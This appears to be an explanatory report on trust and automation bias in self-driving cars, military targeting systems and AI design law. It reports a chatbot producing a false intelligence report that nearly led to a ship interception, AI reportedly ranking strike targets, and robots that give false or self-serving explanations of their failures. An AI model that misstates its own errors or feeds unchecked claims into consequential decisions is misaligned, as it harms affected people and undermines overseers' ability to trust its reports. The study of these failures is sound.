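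Even drivers who know that the system is on may respond late. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) compared the two kinds of driving in a simulator. When the automation was driving, people started responding to hazards later and came closer to a collision. Most of those driving by hand acted before the danger had fully developed.

*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022) found that people blame drivers even for crashes that those drivers could not reasonably have avoided. That is hard on someone who has supervised the car for an hour and then has a second or two to react. It may also reduce the pressure on manufacturers to change a design that depends on such reactions.

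Driver assistance can also behave in ways that lead people to stop using it. In interviews described in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Tesla users complained of "phantom braking", in which the car brakes hard for no apparent reason. One driver stopped using the system for about a month after the car slowed almost instantly from about 80 mph to 40 on an interstate in perfect weather. Others said the car prompted them to put their hands on the wheel when their hands were already there.

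In phantom braking, a car brakes for a hazard that isn't there. To the driver, this can look the same as braking for something real that the driver has missed, as when the car in Tanevska's experiment slowed for a hidden school. An explanation can show the driver which has happened. If the display shows "vehicle ahead" on an empty road, the driver knows that the car is wrong.

### Why do people distrust self-driving cars?

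People who refuse to ride in a self-driving car may dislike not knowing how it makes decisions. They may also have heard about crashes or have no experience with such cars. Each of these reasons would need a different remedy.

There is only modest evidence that opacity lowers trust in self-driving cars. More information raised trust only slightly in Tanevska's experiment. Tanevska and colleagues also describe a simulator study in which people judged an automated car trustworthy and safe whatever kind of feedback it gave them. In another study, which used virtual reality, a complete picture of the car's surroundings made the ride less stressful, and people who had seen it were more willing to try a real automated car. An informative display may therefore help persuade people to take a first ride, even if it does little for their trust afterwards.

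Designers can make people more willing to ride in an automated car without making them trust it more. *From perceived typicality of in-vehicle stylistic cues to autonomous vehicle acceptance* (Pan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 people about the driving style, interior and screens of automated cars. Participants who thought these were good examples of their intended styles, such as "sporty" or "minimalist", felt more capable of using such a car and were more inclined to do so, but did not trust it more. Pan and colleagues suggest that trust may depend more on evidence of competence and safety. The survey cannot show cause and effect, but it gives a reason not to treat sales as proof of trust.

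Failures clearly reduce trust when people experience them directly, but the effect may not last. The Tesla driver came back after about a month. Tanevska and colleagues describe a virtual-reality experiment in which most passengers regained their trust in the car within a reasonable time after it behaved faultily. Aggressive driving also lowered trust, while predictable, defensive driving raised it.

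People who have never ridden in a self-driving car have no good rides to weigh against a crash in the news. In 2018 they had few other sources of information either. US regulators asked companies to publish assessments of their own safety, partly to build public trust, but did not require it. Arizona required a written statement from companies that tested cars with nobody inside, but had no process for checking whether it was accurate. The public therefore lacked reliable evidence of how often the cars failed. Most people in Tempe could have learned much more from a trustworthy record of Uber's failures than from a full account of its software's classification rules.

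Experience appears to be the strongest influence on trust, although the evidence is indirect. After half an hour in a car that drove well, many of Volvo's employees trusted it so much that they did not stop it from hitting things. But the researchers did not measure trust before the drive, and people who work for a carmaker may have started out more trusting than most. Comparing people who have and have not used driverless taxis would not settle the question by itself, because people who already trust the cars are likely to ride first. A fair test would offer rides to people chosen at random and measure their trust before and after.

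Lack of experience is the most plausible main reason for distrust among people who have never been in a self-driving car. Crashes probably matter more to them than to regular riders, and unclear decisions matter most when a car does something unexpected. If that is right, uneventful rides will reassure people more than explanations will. Building trust this way is reasonable if the car needs no supervision and has a good safety record, but in a car that still needs a driver's attention, uneventful rides lead the driver to stop expecting trouble.

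## What has happened with military systems?

Soldiers may refuse to use a machine that would have protected them, or let one fire at the wrong target because they have learned to trust it. Defence planners have written a great deal about refusal, which they see as an obstacle to fielding new technology, but the best-documented accidents involve too much trust.

### Why commanders might leave a capable system unused

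The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined this problem in its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016). The board wanted the US military to adopt autonomous systems faster. Unmanned aircraft already made up 40% of the military's aircraft, but people still operated the vast majority of its unmanned systems by remote control.

Unlike warehouse managers, commanders usually cannot simplify the surroundings to suit the machine, and an enemy may be trying to deceive it, so they have more reason to be cautious. The board listed six barriers to trust.

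| Barrier | Why it makes trust difficult |
|---|---|
| The machine senses and reasons differently from people | It may use data that its human teammates lack, and reach conclusions in ways they would not. |
| It has little awareness of itself or its surroundings | It may not notice that an enemy is faking its GPS signal, or that conditions are outside what its designers planned for. |
| People cannot easily observe, predict, redirect or audit it | They may be unable to stop it in time or find out afterwards why it acted. |
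| People and machine do not understand each other's goals | In many automation-related airliner accidents of the 1990s, the crew and the flight computer were trying to do different things, such as land and climb away. |
| The interface is poor | Pointing and clicking can be too slow in an emergency. |
| The machine learns | Its abilities and limits can change after testers have approved it. |

Unclear machine decisions explain only some of the cases on this list. If an enemy fakes a drone's GPS signal, the drone could produce a clear and complete explanation of its route and still be in the wrong place.

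The board based the list on expert judgement and did not measure how often distrust keeps systems out of use. Some systems may go unused because they don't work well enough, and declining to use those is appropriate reliance. In *Trusted Partners*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) judged that most military uses of machine learning were not ready for deployment because the systems could not reliably handle unfamiliar situations.

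When a system works, distrusting it can mean losing its benefits. Konaev and colleagues cite an estimate that supply convoys would put 37% fewer soldiers at risk if unmanned trucks followed a lead truck with soldiers in it. An army whose soldiers refused to drive with those trucks would lose that protection. Konaev and colleagues call this kind of shortfall a "trust gap".

Konaev and colleagues also found that few US military research programmes on AI or autonomy studied trust directly. Most of the wider research on trust concerned older systems that follow fixed rules, so they could not say whether opaque machine learning would make soldiers trust machines too much or too little. Some of the research they cite suggests too much, because operators became more likely to accept a machine's decision without question as they found it harder to work out what had influenced it.

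A survey of US service members suggests that their trust in AI systems depends heavily on what the systems are for. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* reports that they trusted systems more when the systems did non-lethal work such as gathering intelligence, had human supervision and rarely misidentified targets. The survey measured stated trust, however, and Army aviators' stated trust did not predict how much they used automation in a simulator.

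### Is a predictable weapon enough?

Heather Roff and David Danks argue that soldiers cannot trust an autonomous weapon the way they trust other equipment. In *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they define such a weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, responds to changing conditions and plans beyond its immediate goal. Existing missile-defence systems do much less.

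Their argument rests on a distinction between two types of trust. "Thin" trust means knowing what something will do, which requires it to be predictable and reliable in familiar conditions. A soldier needs only thin trust in a rifle. "Thick" trust means knowing why someone acts, which makes it possible to predict their actions in unrehearsed conditions. Soldiers need thick trust in each other because training cannot cover everything that happens in a battle.

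An autonomous weapon is useful because it adapts to new conditions, but this means soldiers cannot predict its behaviour as they can a rifle's. They are also unlikely to know why it acts as it does, and it may not have anything like human beliefs or desires for them to understand. Roff and Danks conclude that, at least for weapons in the near future, more autonomy leads to less trust.

A good test record does not solve the problem, because a weapon may face conditions its testers did not try. Suppose it makes the right decision 99% of the time in tested conditions, but a fifth of its engagements in a war happen in other conditions. Overall, it could be right anywhere from 79% to just over 99% of the time, depending on how it performs in those other conditions. To narrow that range, a commander needs more tests or some understanding of how the weapon will respond.

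A commander could also limit the weapon to settings in which it has been tested. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that unreliability should affect how, when and where armed forces use these weapons, but does not justify a blanket conclusion about them. This restriction suits a machine that hunts mines in a closed stretch of sea, but is less helpful when an army wants the weapon because it can adapt.

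Roff and Danks propose three ways an army could build trust in autonomous weapons, separately or together. It could give each weapon a specialist handler, as it does with military dogs. It could train the weapon with its whole unit, in boot camp or on low-risk missions. It could also change how it develops and buys weapons so that everyone involved understands them.

The comparison with dogs weakens the argument a little. A handler knows some of a dog's motives, but much of the trust comes from months of watching the dog work. Long experience may therefore partly make up for not knowing why a machine acts as it does, provided the machine does not change. If it keeps learning, or receives a new software version every few months, some of that experience will be out of date.

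It is doubtful that people actually trust machines less when the machines are more autonomous. Roff and Danks give good reasons why soldiers *should* hesitate to trust an adaptive weapon, but people often trust machines without good grounds, and in 2003 US soldiers trusted a much simpler machine too much.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is a US missile-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can fire automatically. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

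On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry, the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The aircraft therefore appeared to the soldiers operating the battery to be attacking them. Their equipment sent it an electronic request for identification and received no reply.

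The soldiers had about a minute to decide. They could not easily check the classification against other information because their battery's communications equipment had not arrived and they lacked a wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The second shootdown happened on 2 April, when two US Navy F/A-18s approached Patriot batteries in central Iraq after a mission over Baghdad. Konaev and colleagues describe how the system misclassified the lead aircraft as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to "ready". Because the system was in automatic mode, readying the launchers caused it to fire a few seconds later. The attack killed the pilot.

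Officers in that position need to know what the machine will do next more than they need to know how it classified the target. The order to get ready was in effect an order to fire. Not knowing the machine's current mode may be the most dangerous gap in understanding, as with drivers who don't realise that their car's automation is off.

Investigators partly blamed both shootdowns on the operators' uncritical trust in automation. Konaev and colleagues say this trust arose because the operators were relatively junior, the Army's air-defence culture encouraged it, and training gave them too little practice at telling friendly aircraft from hostile aircraft and missiles. The operators also feared that Iraq would attack advancing troops with chemical weapons, which made hesitating seem dangerous.

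In 2005, a Defense Science Board task force similarly found that the electronic identification equipment had performed poorly, that Patriot units did not share enough information with the rest of the force, and that the system operated too automatically. It recommended more human oversight and control.

The task force also pointed out that allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties near some 60 Patriot units, which could have produced millions of radar observations of friendly aircraft. Even if the units misjudged only one observation in a million, a few serious errors would be likely. The Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so a warning of an incoming missile could have a substantial chance of being false even if the system identified almost everything correctly.

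An explanation from the machine might not have saved the Tornado. The system could have accurately shown the soldiers that the object was descending towards them and had not identified itself, but they needed a reason to doubt the classification, such as the position of known friendly flights or the poor match between the classification rules and Iraq's weapons. The British inquiry criticised those rules because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of the threat that Iraq posed.

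### Does experience protect people from automation bias?

Experience with a machine can make people less watchful, so better training, the obvious remedy, may not be enough. Konaev and colleagues describe a flight-simulator experiment in which 25 pilots saw an automated warning of an engine fire. Every pilot shut the engine down, even though its other readings were normal. The pilots also missed 55% of other automation failures, such as a wrongly loaded altitude. More experienced pilots were less likely to notice failures.

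Shutting down the engine was not necessarily careless, since ignoring a real fire could be much worse than losing one engine for no reason. The missed failures are better evidence of overtrust, because noticing a wrong altitude would have taken the pilots very little effort.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how experience with AI in general affects people's reliance on it. Their aircraft-identification experiment included 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants could receive advice from a human or an AI system, so the researchers could see whether people deferred to AI too readily or avoided it.

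Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among people with the most. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. Task difficulty and people's self-confidence also affected the results.

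If the same pattern holds in armed forces, a short course on AI could do harm by moving soldiers from mild suspicion to overconfidence. But the experiment compared people who already had different backgrounds rather than training anyone, and those with the most AI knowledge may differ in other ways. The participants were also members of the public, and no lives were at stake.

The result is consistent with the one about experienced pilots because the two groups had different kinds of experience. A pilot who has flown with a reliable system for years has mostly learned that it works, while someone who has studied AI has probably also learned how it fails. Practice with false tracks would therefore help a Patriot crew more than additional hours in which the system is right.

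### Maven and the school in Minab

In newer military systems, AI helps people decide what to attack. The main US example is the Maven Smart System, which runs on software from the company Palantir. According to Air Force Times, it combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals in one interface, classifies targets and recommends weapons. The United States used it in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

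Accounts differ on what Anthropic's Claude did within the system. Air Force Times reports that it ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Both accounts could be accurate, since ranking targets can strongly influence which ones people choose without creating new ones.

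On the first day of the war, a US cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Reported death tolls range from more than 150 to more than 170, and most of the dead were children. The site had once been part of a military base.

The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes a preliminary assessment by Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. US intelligence maps did not show that a building had long ago become a school, and the building ended up on an AI-generated target list. The association still considers it unclear whether AI played a role in the strike on the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.

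Officials have mostly blamed people for the deadly school strike in Iran. Some told The New York Times that investigators had looked at whether AI models or other software were at fault, but that human error was more likely. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports the same view from former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Maven project, told the LA Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism.

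Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) cites press reports that blame over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

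Several of these people have a stake in the answer. Palantir and Anthropic sell the software, and officials who want to keep using it have a reason to blame an outdated map. Critics of military AI have a reason to blame the software. An expert quoted in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) said an AI error was possible but hard to establish, because outsiders don't know what intelligence went into the system or how it reaches its decisions.

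People and AI may both have contributed to the mistake. If the school building was on an old list of military sites, a person had failed to update the record. Software could then have turned that record into a target much faster than people used to, leaving less time for anyone to notice the error. It is not publicly established whether Maven selected or ranked the school, what the reviewers saw, or how long they spent on it.

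The pace of the campaign doesn't show how long people spent reviewing each target. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but people can review targets in parallel, and planners may have prepared many of them before the war. Working around the clock, twenty reviewers would have had almost half an hour for each target, while four would have had less than six minutes.

Showing more of the system's reasoning would have helped only if it revealed the age of the record. A hypothetical message such as "Listed as part of a military compound" sounds like a good reason to attack, while one such as "Last checked ten years ago" would have given a reviewer cause to look at a recent photograph. In the convoy experiment described earlier, showing the age of a report made people accept more bad advice, so the display would also need instructions for reviewers on what to do about an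 old record.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In another case from the same war, people nearly acted on AI's advice, apparently without knowing they were using AI. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN article, describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

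Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* summarises an account of the error from CNN's sources. An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which military officials treated like any other.

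Four sources told CNN that the military moved towards intercepting the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air. One source said the report "almost started a war". Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered that AI had helped produce it and called the operation off.

The account depends on anonymous sources, and other outlets have mainly repeated CNN's reporting. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment. But the account is specific and describes a plausible way for an error to spread.

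The standard format probably made the false claim more convincing. This is trust by category, one of the shortcuts that Lee and See describe. Officers know that an intelligence report normally reflects an analyst's judgement, so they had little reason to suspect that this one contained a chatbot's guess. A label saying that AI had identified the cargo would not have explained the model's reasoning, but it might have prompted someone to check the manifest sooner.

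Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* adds that several of CNN's sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust AI without enough scrutiny. This is only their impression, and experience in checking intelligence may matter more than age. Some officials also blamed pressure to produce reports faster. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that analysts and officials knew of no single set of guidelines for using AI across the military and intelligence agencies.

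### What US policy requires

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, sets the rules for autonomous weapons. The January 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before deployment.

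The 2023 directive exempts some supervised systems from that extra review, including those that defend bases against attacks too fast for people to handle one by one. The Patriot provides this kind of defense. The exemption makes sense because waiting for human approval could let a missile through, but it applies when soldiers have the least time to notice a mistake.

The directive also requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand. But an operator can understand the interface and know how to switch the weapon off without understanding how its software recognised a target.

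The directive governs weapons, so it applies much less to software that recommends targets for people to approve, or to a chatbot that helps write an intelligence report. Those uses are growing quickly. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to give advanced AI tools to the department's three million personnel. One of CNN's sources complained of "no real guidance" on how human involvement in targeting is supposed to protect civilians.

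In *Reconciling Trust and Control*, McFarland observes that states in international talks discuss how people can constrain the behaviour of military AI but almost never discuss trusting a system to behave as intended. Military engineers, by contrast, often make trust an explicit goal. A commander has to consider both control and trust, because the power to stop a machine is of little use to someone who trusts it too much to intervene.

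### Can people exercise judgement over advice they cannot see behind?

Critics of human approval argue that a person who cannot see why a machine chose a target can only accept the choice. The person may be legally responsible for the strike, but the machine has in effect made the decision. If the strike goes wrong, the person may be blamed for an error they had no realistic way to find, like drivers blamed after having a second or two to correct their car.

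Many supporters of human oversight accept part of this criticism. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) acknowledge that people may understand a system poorly, be unable to monitor every step, react too slowly or suffer from automation bias, so putting a human in the loop does not guarantee that the human can intervene.

However, they argue that people can use opaque systems responsibly if they have good judgement and know the basics of what the system does. In one of their examples, security staff use an opaque program to flag possible threats, and it flags an unarmed person. A staff member reviews the video, sees no weapon and takes no action. The staff member can recognise the mistake without knowing why the program made it.

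Wood and Rebera also think that some relevant considerations cannot be programmed. A targeting system may correctly identify enemy soldiers it is lawful to attack, but miss a moral reason to spare them. An experienced officer might recognise that reason at once without being able to state it as a rule. On this view, the officer contributes something that a full explanation of the system's calculations would not.

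Critics can reply that intuition is hardest to trust when nobody can check it. An officer may suspect a target out of prejudice, or approve it because the machine's confidence has already shaped their impression. A wrong map can also mislead people of good character. The reviewers at Minab could have been conscientious and still had no reason to expect children in a building marked as military.

Wood and Rebera describe judgement as a finite resource. A conscientious officer who can properly assess ten targets in a shift may not manage a hundred, so commanders should direct that attention where it matters most. This supports limiting how many recommendations each person reviews, though doing so would sacrifice some of the speed that makes the software attractive.

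The two sides disagree less when the reviewer has time and independent evidence. The security staff could look at the video, and the officers in the ship case could go back to the intelligence behind the report. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had a minute and very little information apart from what the system showed them. Seeing the machine's reasons might have made them feel more responsible for the decision without helping them make a much better one.

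Explanations matter more when the reviewer has to judge the program's reasons. If a program labels someone a fighter because of their phone contacts, a photograph will not show whether the label is right. A reviewer who doesn't know the program relied on those contacts cannot notice that the contacts are the person's relatives. In such cases the critics have the stronger argument, and it is hard to say that a reviewer who gives approval without access to the evidence has exercised judgement.

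Armed forces could test whether their reviewers exercise judgement by planting known errors in training exercises, such as a hospital marked as a barracks, and counting how many the reviewers reject. They would also have to count the good recommendations the same reviewers reject, since someone who rejected everything would catch every error. When Anthropic tried a similar method on programmers, most approved the dangerous command. Soldiers choosing targets may be far more careful than those paid testers, but requiring human approval does not by itself make them careful.

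## Can trust be built in while a system is designed?

One argument for addressing trust during design is that engineers decide what a machine will show and when it will act before anyone trains a reviewer to catch its mistakes. Users form expectations of a machine early, often before they have used it, based on what its design reveals. When those expectations are wrong, people misuse the machine or don't use it at all. On this view, designers should treat trust as a requirement, like speed or cost, rather than leave it to trainers and salespeople.

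DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, adopted a version of this aim in a programme on explainable AI that ran from 2017 to 2021. According to Atf and Lewis, the programme sought machine-learning methods that would let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems.

### Does the argument hold?

People form expectations of a system early. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) include general attitudes to automation among the sources of misplaced trust, and note that even the term people use for a system affects what they expect of it. But first impressions can change quickly. In the 2015 experiments on algorithm aversion, most people chose the algorithm if they had not yet seen it make errors. Designers therefore have to plan for how people will react to a system's first error, as well as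 for what they expect beforehand.

What people expect of a machine depends only partly on its design. In Lee and See's model, people's beliefs about a machine come from its display, its reputation and gossip. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped create a digital tool that showed their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed explanation of how the tool calculated the figures, but it did not noticeably change whether they intended to use the tool. They trusted it largely because they believed that researchers, rather than a company seeking profit, had made it.

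Wrong expectations can cause misuse, as when Volvo's test drivers assumed that the car would brake. But people also reject machines that they judge correctly. Some participants in the 2015 experiments recognised that the algorithm was better on average and still chose the human forecasts, so correcting their expectations would not have helped them.

There is some direct evidence that design works better than instruction. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice*, telling people to check the display did not make them more accurate, but a more transparent display made them more accurate and faster, and lowered their reported workload. Still, Lee and See recommend training as well as design, and Atf and Lewis argue that people have to keep reassessing an AI system because it keeps changing. A display designed for one version of the software may give a false impression of a later version.

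### Records, simpler machines and stated limits

Lee and See advise designers to show how the machine has performed in the past and to simplify its operation so that users can understand it.

A machine's performance record is most useful when users can compare it with their own, as in the soldier task. It is much less informative about rare failures. A machine that fails once in 100 uses has about a 5% chance of completing 300 uses without failing, so even a long record without failures cannot rule out a failure rate that would be unacceptable in a car or a weapon.

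Simplifying a machine can make it less accurate, and users then have to catch a larger share of its errors to compensate. Suppose a complicated machine is right 90% of the time, and its users accept 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They are then right 83% of the time, by the formula given earlier for two-option decisions. If a simpler version is right only 85% of the time, and users still accept 90% of its right answers, they have to reject about 43% of its wrong answers, instead of 20%, to do as well. The apartment experiments give little reason to expect such an improvement, since a simple, clear model did not help people correct its worst mistakes.

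Designers can also state what a machine is for and where it fails. This takes little effort and is fair to users, but Volvo's experiment showed that it does not reliably prevent crashes. It is safer for the machine to enforce its limits where it can, for example by not switching on outside the roads it was built for. However, a car cannot enforce a limit it does not detect, as with the garbage bag in Volvo's experiment.

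### Testing with the people who will use it

Designers can find out what users expect of a machine by testing it with them before its release. Such tests can reveal problems that questions would miss. In Volvo's experiment, asking drivers whether they had understood the manual would not have predicted the crashes. Small tests can find common problems. A misunderstanding that affects one user in ten has a 41% chance of appearing at least once among five testers, and an 88% chance among twenty.

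The testers also have to resemble the eventual users, which they rarely do in research. Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed 96 papers on methods for matching people's trust to what a machine can do. The papers included 61 laboratory studies and 40 online ones, but no field studies. Of the laboratory studies, 29 explicitly recruited students and only eight recruited experts. This research therefore does not show whether the methods work in a cockpit or a hospital.

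Wischnewski and colleagues included a study only if it measured people's trust, defined how capable the machine was and compared the two. They left out studies that only checked whether an explanation raised trust, because nobody can tell whether a rise is appropriate without knowing how good the machine is. A company testing its own product could apply the same rule. Besides asking whether customers trust the product more than last year's, it would define how capable the product is and compare that with their trust.

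### Giving users some control

Of these methods, giving users control has the best evidence. People are more willing to use an algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, and Dietvorst and colleagues tested how much control this takes. Participants predicted the percentile ranks of 20 real high-school students on a maths test, using nine facts about each student, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The researchers told them that a statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and most participants then had to choose in advance between the model's forecasts and their own. The first experiment had 288 participants and the second had 816.

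| What people could change if they chose the model | Chose the model | Average change they made (percentiles) |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: nothing | 32% | none |
| First experiment: any 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | 5.3 |
| First experiment: every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 4.7 |
| Second experiment: nothing | 47% | none |
| Second experiment: every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |
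| Second experiment: every forecast, by up to 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| Second experiment: every forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |

Many more people chose to use the model, which forecast better than they did, when they could adjust its forecasts by up to two percentiles. As a result, they made more accurate forecasts than people who couldn't adjust it. The adjustments themselves did little to correct the model, since they could raise or lower its average error by at most two percentiles.

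A third experiment, with 818 people, tested whether the benefit lasts once people have seen the model's errors. Participants made ten forecasts, learned how they had done, and then chose a method for ten more. Those who had been free to adjust the model were more satisfied with the process, more likely to think the model forecast better than they did, and more likely to choose it again.

But control seems to increase reliance on any imperfect adviser, good or bad. Dietvorst and colleagues report in a supplementary experiment that people were also more willing to use the forecasts of a previous participant, who was no expert, if they could modify them. Control helped with the test scores because the model was better than the people at forecasting them. If the model had been worse, letting people modify its forecasts would have encouraged misuse.

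The method also suits some tasks better than others. A forecaster has time to adjust a number, and Army aviators did better when they decided for themselves when to hand over a task. But being able to brake doesn't help a driver who expects the car to stop by itself.

### Correcting misplaced trust during use

A machine could also detect signs of misplaced trust and respond to them. Wischnewski and colleagues distinguish such adaptive methods from static ones, which treat every user alike. They suggest that a machine could step in when a user engages unusually often or rarely with its advice. Misplaced trust is easier to detect when a person answers each recommendation than when the machine works alone, because a passenger or supervisor may do very little that the machine can observe.

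A machine that warns users about misplaced trust must first detect it, which is the harder problem. Someone who accepts 50 recommendations in a row may be careless, or the recommendations may all be right. If the machine could identify the wrong ones, it could correct them. In practice it can only estimate when trust is misplaced, and many of its warnings will be false. Suppose users trust a machine too much on 10 occasions in 100, and a detector catches 8 of these but also raises a false alarm on 18 of the other 90. Only 8 of its 26 warnings are then justified, and users will probably learn to dismiss them.

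Even good detection may not be enough. The prompts in the vehicle experiment did not improve accuracy, and Volvo's reminders to watch the road did not ensure that drivers braked.

### Repairing trust after an error

Designers also have to decide what a machine does after it fails. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) lists the usual options as apologies, denials, explanations and promises. An apology is supposed to encourage forgiveness, and an explanation is supposed to give people information they lacked.

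None of the strategies tested for repairing trust in robots works very well. In a pooled analysis of 22 studies with 3,763 participants, described by the University of Michigan School of Information, they had a small overall effect compared with making no attempt at repair. Apologies and explanations worked best.

Denial and promises are riskier. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites experiments in which denying a fault was sometimes worse than doing nothing. In the online experiment in *Robot Broken Promise?*, people lost more trust in a robot that broke a promise than in one that gave a general apology. A designer should therefore let a machine promise to do better only if an engineer has fixed the fault.

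The evidence conflicts on whether a robot should blame itself. *WSM-Aware HRI* reports that apologies in which the robot accepts blame are effective across several kinds of failure. However, *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which the most effective explanation blamed outside factors. These results may be compatible, because the first compares apologies with denials and the second compares different explanations. Blaming outside factors may also restore undeserved trust if the explanation is false, as when a machine attributes its own software fault to a wet floor.

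Research on repairing trust often overlooks the danger of restoring trust in a machine that doesn't deserve it. *When Robots Say No* describes an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which a robot kept making errors, and no repair strategy brought trust back to its original level. The paper suggests that people may not have had time to recover between errors. But people are right to trust a robot less if it keeps failing, and a strategy that fully restored their trust would have harmed them. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) found that apologies worked better on people who were already inclined to trust, and these people may most need to stay wary.

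### Is trust the right goal?

Critics object that designing for trust can produce unwarranted trust. A friendly voice, the option to adjust a machine's output by two percentiles, and a well-timed apology can each increase trust or reliance without improving the machine. On this view, designers should make the machine trustworthy and let trust follow.

Atf and Lewis use Dwyer's distinction between two ways of seeking trust. "Trust enforcement" means presenting selected information so that people will trust a system. "Trust empowerment" means giving them all the relevant information and letting them decide how far to trust it. Advertising only a car's best safety figures is enforcement, while publishing a full list of its failures, with the distance driven, is closer to empowerment.

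Hiding an algorithm's errors can sometimes lead people to better decisions. Most people in the 2015 experiments chose the algorithm when they knew nothing about its performance, so a company that hid the algorithm's errors would have steered more of them to the better forecaster. But users cannot distinguish this company from one that hides a bad record. Letting people adjust an algorithm's forecasts is a more honest remedy, because people given that option chose the algorithm knowing how large its errors were.

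Empowerment is also difficult in practice because people can use only so much information, and some of it misleads them, as the age of the reports did in the convoy experiment. Designers still have to choose what to show, and they empower users when they choose information that helps people judge the machine rather than information that makes it look good.

Supporters of designing for trust reply that a sensible version of their goal already meets the objection. Wischnewski and colleagues, for example, aim for calibrated trust, which rules out both unearned trust and unjustified distrust. The reply defends Lee and See, who never asked for greater trust, but not a company that measures success by how much its customers trust it.

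Calibration is also an incomplete goal, because trust in a useless machine is perfectly calibrated if everyone knows it is useless. Improving the machine can matter more, as the earlier 100-case example shows. With the original aid, a person who knew exactly which kinds of case to trust it with got 87 right. If engineers raised its accuracy in the unusual cases from 50% to 80%, someone who followed it every time would get 88 right without having to judge when to trust it. But a person who distrusted the improved aid and never used it would still get only 75, so users also need some way to find out that it has improved.

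### What the rules require

The European Union has turned parts of this argument into law with its AI Act, which aims to foster trustworthy AI (European Commission, *AI Act*). Its strictest design rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores people for credit.

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, what could reduce that accuracy, and the risks from foreseeable misuse. Providers must also describe any features that help explain the output, but the article does not require a full account of how the system reaches each decision.

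The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, "remain aware" of automation bias, override the system and stop it safely. For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities. If each checker catches half of the false matches and their mistakes are independent, a quarter get past both, but two people who see the same misleading image may do little better than one.

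Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias, and that the awareness rule will be hard to enforce. Volvo's results support their doubts about awareness. The Act also requires a design that makes oversight effective. Regulators could test directly whether oversight works by planting errors, and armed forces could do the same with their own reviewers.

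Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late.

| High-risk systems | When Articles 13 and 14 apply |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing | 2 December 2027 |
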